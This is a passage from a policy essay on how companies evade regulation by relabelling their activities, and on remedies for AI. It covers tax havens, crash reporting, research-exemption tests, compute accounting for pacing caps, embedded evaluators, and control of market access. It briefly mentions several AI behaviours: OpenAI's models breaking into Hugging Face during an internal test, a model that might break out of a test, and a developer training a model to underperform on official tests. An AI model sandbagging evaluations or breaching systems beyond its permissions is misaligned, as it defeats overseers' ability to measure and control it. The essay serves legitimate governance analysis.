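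The company pays the same amount whether or not the haven joins, so a haven that refuses gives up €10 million without protecting anyone. The 1986 ship registration treaty gave Panama no comparable reason to sign.

Havens have responded as this reasoning predicts. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) collects reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large revenues from the tax. Guernsey's treasury chief told the Financial Times that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the tax. Ireland expects €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

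A haven's revenue doesn't show whether companies have stopped moving profits there. The OECD's first study of actual behaviour, *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, compared groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after the minimum tax began. The tax raised effective tax rates for groups above the threshold by 1 to 2 percentage points, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). The study found no significant fall in their investment or employment. It estimated the extra revenue for 2024 at €79 billion to €109 billion, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts.

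Evidence on profit shifting itself still comes from a model. The OECD (2026) estimates that the 15% minimum tax will reduce profit shifting by 22.6% to 44.6% compared with having no such tax, and warns that the effects may take time. If that is right, more than half of profit shifting will continue, partly because many large economies tax profits at more than 15%.

Michel (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* that the global minimum tax has disappointed. First-year revenue was about a third of what the OECD had projected in 2023. Michel also says that one year is too short to rule out harm to investment, and calculates from other research that investment could eventually fall by about 8%. But one year is also too short to confirm either that forecast or the OECD's reassurance about investment.

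*Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) found that low-tax countries now compete through incentives and special regimes designed to fit the new rules. Some of these reward real activity, such as running a laboratory with local staff. They can still draw business away from other countries, but to qualify, a company has to move more than its paperwork.

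### The exemption for American groups

The minimum tax puts pressure on havens because other countries will collect any of the tax that the havens don't. In January 2026, the countries that negotiate these rules agreed to remove much of that pressure for corporate groups with an American parent company. This carried out a June 2025 G7 deal, which was made after the US Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies.

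According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), the official justification is that American law already taxes these groups' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. Groups from any country with a suitable tax system can use the exemption, but only the United States qualified when the deal was announced, according to the accounting network RSM. The exemption covers financial years from 1 January 2026.

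The effect depends on whether the haven has its own top-up tax.

| The haven in the example | Group with a French parent | Group with an American parent, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a domestic top-up tax | The haven collects €10 million | The haven collects €10 million |
| Has no domestic top-up tax | France collects €10 million | No other country collects a top-up, though the United States may tax the profit under its own rules |

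OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) stresses that domestic top-up taxes remain a primary part of the system. But a tax haven that mainly hosts American groups now has less reason to keep its top-up tax. If it repealed the tax, those groups might pay less, and no other country could collect the difference under the shared rules.

Michel thinks the exemption has cost little, because American groups already paid a minimum tax at home and the OECD's study found smaller effects on them than on others. The OECD's newer estimate, which accounts for the exemption, is still $91 billion to $155 billion a year, according to EY. Both arguments rely on data from before the exemption began, when tax havens had a strong incentive to introduce top-up taxes.

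### Which remedies held?

Consolidated supervision has lasted for more than 30 years, and later Basel standards kept the principle. It works against transfers within a group because the supervisor's responsibility doesn't depend on which company makes a loan or signs a contract. An AI developer with separate companies for research, computing and sales could raise the same problem, though nobody has tested group-wide duties on AI developers. The rule in Spain and Portugal worked for a similar reason, because a bank that still carried the risk gained no capital relief by setting up a vehicle.

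The swaps rule mostly moved the activity elsewhere, because it was triggered by a promise that banks could easily delete. Higher capital requirements had a similar but milder effect, since some borrowers turned to foreign banks. A lender can escape a lending standard that covers the whole market only by giving up the borrower, which is a much greater loss than deleting a promise.

The BCCI reforms and the minimum tax depended mainly on powerful states. Offshore centres had good reason to accept consolidated supervision when their banks could otherwise lose access to New York or London. Tax havens introduced top-up taxes because larger economies would otherwise have collected the money. The United States was powerful enough to obtain an exemption that a small jurisdiction such as Guernsey could not have won.

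The OECD's members have promised to review that exemption by 2029, according to Skadden's *OECD Publishes Pillar Two* (2026). Company accounts from 2026 onward should show its effect. If American groups report a growing share of their profits in places without a top-up tax, and European groups don't, the exemption will have reopened part of the exit.

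## How can regulators check a declared status?

A tax inspector can check a multinational's claims about its profits against its accounts. AI regulators seldom have a comparable record of what a system does, so they often have to take a company's word that the system is research or that a person supervises it. Some remedies tie duties to events that a company can't rename, so that the declared status matters less. Others give officials or outsiders the evidence to check that status.

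### Crash reports for supervised and driverless cars

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes of automated cars whether or not a person was supervising. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) covers both driverless systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. The agency served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

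NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a company on the list to report a serious crash if the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. It must do so even if the company calls the system driver assistance or the car handed control back to its driver just before impact.

NHTSA already had the legal power to demand such reports. Its older rules collected too little information, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, which argues for renewing the order. Under those rules, companies reported only every three months, could leave out a death if nobody had alleged a defect, and didn't have to identify cars with automation.

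An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 relaxed the order.

| Most serious result of the crash | Deadline before the amendment | Driverless system now | Driver assistance now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian | One day | Five days | Five days |
| An airbag goes off | Five days | Five days | Five days |
| A tow truck removes the car | Five days | Five days | No report |
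| Lesser property damage | Monthly for driverless systems, no report for driver assistance | Monthly, for example if damage will probably exceed $1,000 | No report |

Some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA defends the longer deadline by pointing out that the shorter one made companies keep staff available at weekends, and that its own follow-up often began several days later. It estimates that paperwork has fallen from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208, partly because companies now have more practice. In 2026 it asked for approval to continue for three more years.

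The amendment also made reporting depend more on how a system is labeled. If a car needs a tow after a crash that hurt nobody and set off no airbag, the company now has to report the crash only if the system counts as driverless. NHTSA says that under earlier versions companies sometimes reported driver assistance as a driverless system, or the reverse. Labeling a driverless system as driver assistance can now keep this kind of crash out of the data, though not a fatal one.

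The reports have helped NHTSA find problems. In September 2026 it began investigating comma.ai, which sells a device that adds driver assistance to ordinary cars, after five crashes that killed three people and injured 11. The agency had learned of the crashes from reports under the order, a consumer complaint and contacts with police, according to Lambert (2026), *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. Comma told drivers in its fine print to stay alert, so any one crash might have looked like a driver's mistake, but the five together suggested that the software may have failed to respond to stopped or slow vehicles ahead.

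The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes a May 2026 investigation into Avride, a developer of driverless cars, over 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software might change lanes without yielding. Uber had argued in California that the permit rules did not cover its test cars because they had a monitor, but NHTSA investigated Avride even though its cars had monitors too.

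The data can't show whose cars are safest, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. Recording equipment also varies. A company whose cars transmit detailed data learns of most crashes almost immediately, while one whose cars send very little may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. Since the duty to report begins when a company receives notice of a crash, a company that collects less data will report fewer crashes and may look safer. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the description of a crash and whether the car was operating in conditions it was built for.

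The main objection to this kind of trigger is that it works only after something has gone wrong, and only if somebody notices. People notice a wrecked car, but a job applicant whom software wrongly rejects usually never finds out why. The trigger therefore suits AI incidents that leave evidence with a victim. A rule requiring companies to report whenever one of their AI systems entered another organisation's network without permission would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, whether or not the model had been released.

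### Making the developer prove that a system is research

Where a law exempts research, it can require whoever claims the exemption to prove that it applies. American judges put this burden on Duke University, and a Dutch court put a similar one on Uber when the company said that its staff made the decisions. The operator bears the burden because it holds the records.

A test for AI could borrow from the whaling case, where the research had to justify the scale of the killing, and from SCHUFA, where the court looked at what banks did with a score. It might read as follows.

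A developer may treat an AI system as research only if it can show, from records made at the time, that:

1. the system serves a written research question, and that question justifies how widely the developer uses it
2. no company in the developer's corporate group relies on the system's output for products, customers or routine business
3. the system does not affect people outside the group, except those who have agreed to take part.

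The exemption ends on the day any of these stops being true.

Suppose a financial group keeps its credit model in a subsidiary it calls a research laboratory. The laboratory publishes papers about the model, and a sister bank uses the model's scores to decide 50,000 loan applications a year. The model fails the test because the bank relies on the scores and the applicants never agreed to an experiment. An official could confirm this from the bank's loan files without judging the quality of the papers.

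An AI company's unreleased model is harder to classify. Suppose 40 researchers study how the model plans long tasks, while 2,000 engineers use it to write training code for the company's next commercial model. The company says both uses are research, because AI research is done by writing such code. Its written research question about planning justifies the researchers' work, but doesn't explain why the engineers need the model every day.

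The company could respond by writing a broader question, such as how to build a better model. The result would depend on what "routine business" means. If the term includes all work on future products, a commercial laboratory could hardly ever claim the exemption, much as *Madey* left universities with almost no defence. If it excludes such work, the model could do a large part of the company's engineering without any duties applying. A reasonable compromise would be to end the exemption once the company keeps and uses what the model produces, which would exempt the planning study but not the engineers' use. Even then, the company and the regulator could disagree about a researcher's experiment that unexpectedly yields code worth keeping.

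The test covers the whole corporate group because a company could otherwise put the model in one subsidiary and its use in another. Bank supervisors adopted consolidated supervision for a similar reason. SB 53 already adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, and a law could do the same with their training runs. But a group-wide duty depends on how the law defines the group, and an independent contractor might do the same work from outside it. A large conglomerate would also have to track what dozens of subsidiaries do with a shared model.

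The strongest objection to the test is that officials must judge a company's reasons after the event. A developer with good lawyers can produce a research plan for almost anything, so records of actual use deserve more weight than the plan.

### Measuring capability or use

Lawmakers could avoid much of the argument over a model's declared status by basing legal duties on what the model can do. A model that can break into a well-defended network is equally dangerous whether its developer calls it a product or an experiment.

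One candidate measure is pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. As Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal, each company would promise not to go below a given loss until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Better training methods lower the loss just as more computing power does, so a company couldn't avoid the threshold by training more efficiently, as it can with a compute threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR commentator who considers loss "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

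A shared limit on loss would miss what models learn in later training, and it would mean little unless companies measured loss on the same text. Publishing loss figures can also help competitors, and OpenAI acknowledged that its own gave them a clearer picture of where it stood.

Direct tests of ability have their own problems with measurement and access. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A trigger meant to cover internal models would require someone to test them before release, when the developer has the most control over access.

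Companies may also design their products around whatever a rule measures. Yew and colleagues cite Chrysler, which designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck and face looser environmental requirements. A developer could similarly train a model to do badly on one official test while keeping most of its other abilities. Regulators can make this harder by using several tests and keeping some secret, but then companies can't be sure in advance which duties they will have.

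How an AI system is used is easier to observe than what it can do, at least for the organisation using it. A hospital knows whether its doctors consult a chatbot about diagnoses, even if the developer sells it as a general assistant. A duty triggered by that use would apply however the developer marketed the system. But each organisation would have to recognise its own duty, and when employers decided for themselves whether New York City's hiring law covered them, most disclosed nothing. A use-based rule therefore also needs inspections, or some other record that an official can compare with the organisation's account.

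### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed letting outsiders see much more of what happens before release. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures and said it would embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor the three measures.

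Such evaluators could check a declared status directly, which a regulator who sees only the company's filings cannot do. They could look at access logs to see who uses a "research" model, or ask engineers how often they overrule an agent they supposedly supervise.

METR has already tried a version of this at Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR studied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the speedup.

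The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In the public version of an August report, the company said that AI was making its research much faster, but less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version put the most likely speedup only slightly below two times and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. Anthropic's public statement was not false, but it gave readers a different impression from the full report, and outsiders could not have known this from the public version alone.

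The public still had to take most of METR's conclusions on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose how much they relied on redacted material. It also warned that much of that material could plausibly be read in several ways.

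An evaluator who depends on an invitation has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and Anthropic could decline to invite it again. Either a legal right of access or a rule letting evaluators send unredacted findings to a regulator, while the company removes trade secrets from the public version, would reduce this dependence.

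### Accounting for computing power

Relabelling would become much more tempting if governments limited how fast companies may improve AI. Several proposals from November 2026 would do this through "pacing", or deliberately slowing development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. They would cap the share of computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable, and leave the rest for customers and safety research. California's SB 27 would set a similar limit.

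Suppose the law caps capabilities work at 20% of a company's chips. A company with 100,000 chips may then use 20,000 for that work. If it uses another 5,000 the same way and an auditor accepts them as "safety" or "product" chips, it has 25% more chips on capabilities work than the law intended. Every competitor has the same incentive to misclassify, and one that classifies its work honestly falls behind.

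Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a system of accounts to prevent this:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what kind of chip and for how long.
2. It converts different chips to a common unit and classifies each job as capabilities work or something else.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities.
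4. An outside auditor checks the result, and the company publishes any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.

In a hypothetical example, a company uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities work before the cap and 20% afterwards, while the share used to serve customers rises to 51%.

The classification in the second step is the most contentious part. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer an overly broad definition. They want it to hold even if companies "adjust or reframe their activities" to get around it, and to be simple enough for experts to agree on most cases.

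Westover and Sheffield reason that wrongly leaving work out of the definition is worse than wrongly including it. A harmless project that is included uses up some of the company's room under the cap, but if the definition leaves out a kind of work that speeds up AI, the cap may fail to slow progress, and companies can move more of their work into that category. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does, and they admit that this would be simpler. They reject it because companies would then have no protected room for safety research, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information. If auditors find the narrow exceptions for safety or product work too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping them.

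A broad definition would also affect some safety research. Work on making a model follow instructions more reliably helps safety but also improves the product, so it would count towards the cap. A company close to its cap might cut such work before it cut a project that promised more revenue.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic accounts would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to misreport. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that is a share of all the company's computing power, a firm that reports using 20% for capabilities might really use 26%, nearly a third more than the cap allows. If it is a share of the capabilities figure alone, the true number would be about 21%. The estimate is for a proposed system, and a real audit could do worse. In the version on their group's blog, Larsen and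 Dean (2026) say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every pacing rule needs such accounts, including rules that never mention computing power. A law might, for example, require a company to wait before using a new model internally. To enforce it, an auditor would have to know what all the company's chips were doing and that the list of chips was complete. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) reports that Anthropic's September proposal describes computing power as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Total computing power is probably much easier to verify than the purpose of each job.

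Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that people have embraced pacing although "no one knows what that means" in practice. That is a good reason to work out the definitions before a legislature rushes to adopt a cap. Companies could also start keeping and publishing the accounts before any cap exists, while they have less to gain from misclassifying their work.

### Employees and public registers

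A company's engineers know every day whether its "research" model is writing product code, while even a good auditor sees the company for only a few weeks at a time. An employee was the source for Booth's report on OpenAI's weak monitoring of its test models, which outsiders would have struggled to discover.

Legal protection for whistleblowers makes such disclosures less risky for employees. But a law that protects only people who report a breach gives little protection to someone who reports avoision, which may break no rule. The law would help more if it protected any employee who tells a regulator, in good faith, that a company's description of a system differs from how the company uses it. The main objections are that one employee may misunderstand a large project, and that a disclosure can expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Sending the report to a regulator first mostly addresses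 the second objection. Regulators also can't rely on whistleblowers, because nobody knows how many people kept quiet.

Public registers let outsiders do some of the checking. NHTSA listed five report numbers when it opened the comma.ai investigation, and Lambert found four of them in the public crash data. The fifth may have been missing for an innocent reason, such as a delay in publication, but a journalist could not have noticed the gap without numbered public reports.

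The EU's register of systems that providers have classified as not high-risk could work in a similar way, and would be more useful if it kept old entries with their dates. An official could then see that a provider had changed a system's description a month after a new rule, and ask what had changed in the system itself. The register alone wouldn't show whether an entry is accurate, so officials would need to compare entries with other sources, such as advertisements, public contracts and complaints.

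### The cost to honest research and small firms

These remedies differ widely in how much they would burden small organisations. Crash reporting is a fairly light burden, because a company with few cars has few crashes. NHTSA also heard that smaller firms need less time for each report, which it attributes to their closely monitored fleets. If the 19,208 hours of yearly paperwork were split evenly among the 108 companies first named in the order, each would spend about 180 hours. However, the list has changed, and large fleets presumably do most of the reporting.

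A burden of proof is harder on a small laboratory. A university group that trains 30 small models a year could meet the research test, but only by writing plans and keeping records that nobody may ever read. Regulators could accept a one-page declaration for systems that stay inside the laboratory and have few users, and demand full records only when use grows. They could also give a binding answer in advance to a group that describes its project honestly. Both measures would require staff, and the first would create a threshold that some companies would try to stay below.

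Embedded evaluators and detailed accounts of computing power make sense only for the largest developers. METR spent 11 weeks on one company, and few organisations have staff who can do this work. Westover and Sheffield would treat activities that need little computing power as negligible, which would exempt most academic projects. But a startup that trains one large model could still need much the same logging system as a company a hundred times its size, and would have far less revenue to pay for it.

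## Could control of market access do for AI what ports do for shipping?

Checks on a company's declared status work only if the company has to cooperate. Clearview AI could ignore its European fines, but shipowners just as far away often obey port inspectors.

Ports have power over ships because most ships must call at them, inspectors can go aboard, and detention costs money. An AI equivalent would need to control something that a company can't easily do without, and know enough about the company to decide when to withhold it.

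| Who controls access | What they could refuse | How a company might do without them |
|---|---|---|
| The country where the customers are | Sales of AI products that fail its rules | Sell elsewhere |
| Chip suppliers | Chips for certain buyers or countries | Rent chips, or keep using old ones |
| Cloud and data-centre operators | Computing power for unidentified or unlicensed customers | Build a data centre, or rent one in a laxer country |
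| App stores | A listing in that country | Offer the service on a website |
| Payment firms | Payments from customers | Take cryptocurrency, or charge nothing |
| Deployers inside the country | Use of a foreign model in hiring, lending and so on | Sell directly to individuals |

App stores and payment firms can act quickly, but they know very little about how a developer trained or tested a model. They would mostly carry out decisions a regulator had made. They would also have little power over the anonymous face-search websites that already charge in cryptocurrency.

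### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a system in which a developer's access to foreign markets depends on how well its home country supervises it:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards and set up an International AI Organization (IAIO).
2. Each country licenses its own developers and large data centres. As examples, the proposal suggests covering models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips.
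3. The IAIO checks whether the country has adopted the standards and is able to enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
4. Other countries refuse products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They can also refuse to send that country chips.

Suppose a developer trains a model in country X, which has no AI law, and a carmaker in country Y uses it to write braking software. Certified countries would refuse the cars as well as the model. The carmaker would have a reason to choose a different model, even if Y's government didn't care where the first one came from. A developer that moved to X would escape the rules but also lose customers outside the certified countries.

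Governments often leave it to each other to punish rule-breakers, because doing it themselves reduces their own trade. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that let in uncertified AI would risk losing its own certificate. They admit that this condition would make the system harder to launch, and that the system could collapse if one large market left. The global minimum tax relied on a similar threat, and the United States has already won an exemption from the tax.

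The IAIO would certify countries rather than companies mainly to protect secrets. An international inspector who studied a leading model closely enough to judge its safety might learn how to build it, and could pass that knowledge to a rival state. Under the proposal, the developer's own government would do this inspection. A small country without the staff for this could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies instead.

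But a certificate for a whole country ignores differences between its laboratories, so a careful laboratory in an uncertified country would lose its foreign customers while a careless one in a certified country would keep them. Port inspectors reduce this problem by considering the ship's own record along with its flag's. Trager and colleagues would allow the IAIO or a leading state to make some checks on individual companies, but they expect these checks to be controversial and warn that the checks could make certification less valuable.

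### The precedents in aviation and banking

Aviation already has a system like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it doesn't ground airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses countries against ICAO standards and can bar all of a country's airlines from the United States. China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet ICAO standards, and the EU has similar rules. A country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards.

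The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on a grey or black list. It also assesses whether a country's rules achieve 11 defined outcomes. An AI certifier would also need to test whether rules work in practice, because otherwise a haven could earn its certificate by passing an exemplary law without ever inspecting anyone.

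Trager and colleagues cite encouraging results for both ICAO and the FATF. The number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. By their account, 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Neither comparison isolates the effect of certification. Aircraft and navigation also improved greatly over that period, and compliance with the FATF's recommendations doesn't show how much money criminals still launder.

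The proposal also cites Hoffman and colleagues (2022), who found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. This finding supports the proposal, though governments may attach trade penalties mainly to treaties they already intend to keep.

Aviation had a political advantage that AI lacks. The major powers all wanted aircraft to stop crashing, and they could share safety methods without revealing much that was militarily useful. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the same governments' interests diverge more in AI, and that some might use an IAIO to find out what rival companies can do.

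### What governments have taken up since 2023

No IAIO exists. Governments have gone furthest with export restrictions, mostly for national security reasons. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 it issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers, giving 18 close allies preferential access and countries under arms embargoes almost no access, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The rule made access to chips depend much more on a country's standing with the United States than on how well the country supervised AI. The next administration withdrew it that May.

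Researchers have proposed replacing that criterion with one based on safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would not export large quantities of the best chips to states that failed international safeguards. Under *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), inspectors would visit major buyers, and violators could lose access to chip-design software and updates. Withholding updates would be somewhat like detaining a ship, because it would hurt a buyer that already had its chips.

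Export controls depend on the supplier knowing what happens to chips after the sale. A buyer can resell them to a company in a restricted country, or keep them and rent that company access over the internet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the American controls assume someone can detect both, but provide no means to do so. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce in about a year. These would cover where chips are, whether the companies using them are legitimate, and whether those companies use them for prohibited purposes. The methods could later help to monitor an international agreement.

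*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and suggests building tamper-resistant controls into the chips, so that even hostile buyers would have to operate under them. But a hostile government would hold the chips for years and could hire skilled engineers to defeat the controls. It could also buy chips from a supplier that left the controls out.

In 2026 the United States extended its controls to the use of particular models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, it began requiring a licence for foreign nationals to access an AI company's models, reportedly after someone bypassed their safeguards and exposed dangerous hacking abilities. The company couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June the government exempted certain trusted partners and the company's foreign employees from the licence requirement for the more specialised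 model. The more widely used model became available internationally again on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

This is probably the closest AI has come to a detention in port. It took effect far faster than Europe's fines against Clearview, because the company ran the models on computers it controlled and was within the government's reach. But detaining a ship mostly hurts its owner and the owners of its cargo, whereas here every customer lost access, including Americans whom the rule wasn't aimed at.

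### Cloud providers as checkpoints

Many AI developers rent computing power from cloud providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these providers should help enforce AI law, much as banks check their customers' identities and airlines check passengers. Cloud providers could protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell regulators and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules.

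In its simplest form, the scheme would require a provider to identify who is behind any order for a very large amount of computing power, estimate the size of the job from its billing records, and report the job if it passed a threshold. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, the chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in total. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, and at 40% of full speed the total would be about 6.2 × 10²⁵.

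Both figures are above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but only the higher one is above California's 10²⁶. The bill alone would be enough to alert European officials, while California officials would also need to know how hard the chips had worked. Providers have basic technical data on this. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably also tell a large training run from everyday work answering users' questions, without reading the customer's code or data.

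Without direct access to a customer's code and data, cloud providers can't currently tell what data went into a model or whether the customer tested it for dangerous abilities. A cloud provider is therefore more like a harbour master who records a ship's arrival than an inspector who goes aboard. It could tell a regulator which company to question, but the regulator would still have to judge the answers.

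A developer might try to avoid a report by splitting a training run among several providers, so that each sees a job below the threshold. A regulator could detect this by combining the providers' reports, if all of them reported to it or to authorities that shared information.

Many leading developers own their data centres or work closely with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing power that a company supplies to itself, so that no company could avoid them by calling the supply internal. That closes the gap formally, but the company would be reporting on itself. Even an outside provider depends on its largest customers for revenue, as classification societies depend on shipowners.

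President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI began to give cloud providers this role. It directed the government to make them identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The order, since revoked, did not cover domestic customers, whom Heim and colleagues wanted to add. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require data centres to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Data centres would then be reporting attacks to the government, but not training runs.

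Heim and colleagues say the scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it, since developers could otherwise rent computing power from providers in countries with laxer rules. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* supports this view. It assesses nine areas of AI policy, using criteria that include the scope for regulatory arbitrage, and finds strong benefits from international cooperation on overseeing cloud providers but lower or mixed benefits for the distribution of chips.

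American providers could also lose foreign customers to competitors, because governments and companies abroad may not want their work reported to Washington. Heim and colleagues suggest privacy standards to reassure these customers, but those who distrust the American government may not trust those standards either.

### Enforcing the law against local deployers

Most countries have no leading AI developer and no chip industry, but they all have employers, banks and hospitals that use AI. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue that these "deployer states" have more power than they seem to. A hospital in Lisbon that adapts an American model has its staff, buildings and bank accounts in Portugal, so Portuguese regulators can fine it without help from abroad.

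They also expect deployers to be easier to regulate than model developers. Adapting a model costs far less than training one, so many firms can compete, and none is likely to have the political influence of a large technology company. A firm that follows the rules has a reason to report or sue a competitor that doesn't. Deployers may even want strict rules for developers, since deployers would get safer models and could share liability for failures with the developers.

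New York City's hiring law is a reason for caution. It applies to local employers, who are easy to reach, yet most of those in the study disclosed nothing, and the city did little to find out why. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that countries need regulators and courts with more expertise. Their argument also depends on the market staying competitive. If developers increasingly sell finished AI agents directly to the public, fewer local companies will stand between a foreign developer and its users.

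A deployer can't fix everything wrong with a model. The hospital can test whether a model gives sound advice about its patients, but it can't see how the developer secures the model or whether the next version might break out of a test. It can refuse to buy the model unless the developer provides evidence on these points. One hospital's refusal would hardly matter to a large developer, but a rule requiring every hospital in the EU to do the same would matter to it.

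Hacker and colleagues therefore recommend that deployer states form coalitions to write international technical standards. National standards bodies usually have one vote each, so a small country has more influence in writing standards than by passing a law and trying to apply it abroad. Under the AI Act, companies that follow recognised standards are presumed to comply with the law, which gives foreign developers a practical reason to follow the standards. But that reason comes from the size of the European market, and Hacker and colleagues concede that other countries may struggle to build coalitions as strong.

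### Where the comparison with ports fails

Unlike a ship, an AI model is a set of files that can be copied and run in many places at once. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, and the developer can't switch it off. A country could punish the developer or forbid local companies to use the model, but it couldn't detain the copies. Someone who steals an unpublished model can also carry it across a border on an ordinary storage device.

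A foreign ship has to enter the territory of the country whose port it uses, but a person in Spain can use a model on a server in Texas without any product passing through customs. A government can order internet providers to block the service, although users can often get around the block by routing their traffic through another country. Blocking works better against companies because they need contracts, invoices and support.

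An import rule also requires officials to know what is inside a product. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car which model wrote its braking software, so the importer would have to keep records of every supplier's tools, including the everyday coding assistants that programmers may use without telling anyone. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to adapt. A rule limited to the finished AI system and its main model would be much easier to apply, but it would not cover a car whose braking software was written by a model.

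Some AI harms don't depend on access to a market. If a developer in a haven had run the internal test in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, refusing to buy its products would not have prevented the break-in. Denying market access would also not stop a criminal group from using a downloaded model for fraud, because the group, like the owner of a shadow-fleet tanker, has no European business to lose.

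### Where AI is easier to control than shipping

The Paris agreement's inspectors deal with about 15,000 different ships a year, and owners can hide behind a separate company for each ship. The most powerful AI models come from far fewer businesses. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing risks from their most advanced models. Some developers without a framework may be just as important, but regulators could plausibly know every leading company by name.

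These companies also depend on equipment that is hard to replace or hide. Only a few firms can make the most advanced chips, and training or serving a leading model takes a data centre with tens of thousands of them. A shipowner can register a vessel under a new flag in weeks, but building a data centre of that size takes far longer and requires land, a large supply of electricity and usually the host government's support.

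This advantage may not last for any given level of ability, because training keeps getting more efficient. Trager and colleagues say it is unclear how much future advances will depend on the newest chips. Controlling chips and data centres is most useful for supervising the largest current training runs. It may delay the spread of older capabilities but probably can't prevent it.

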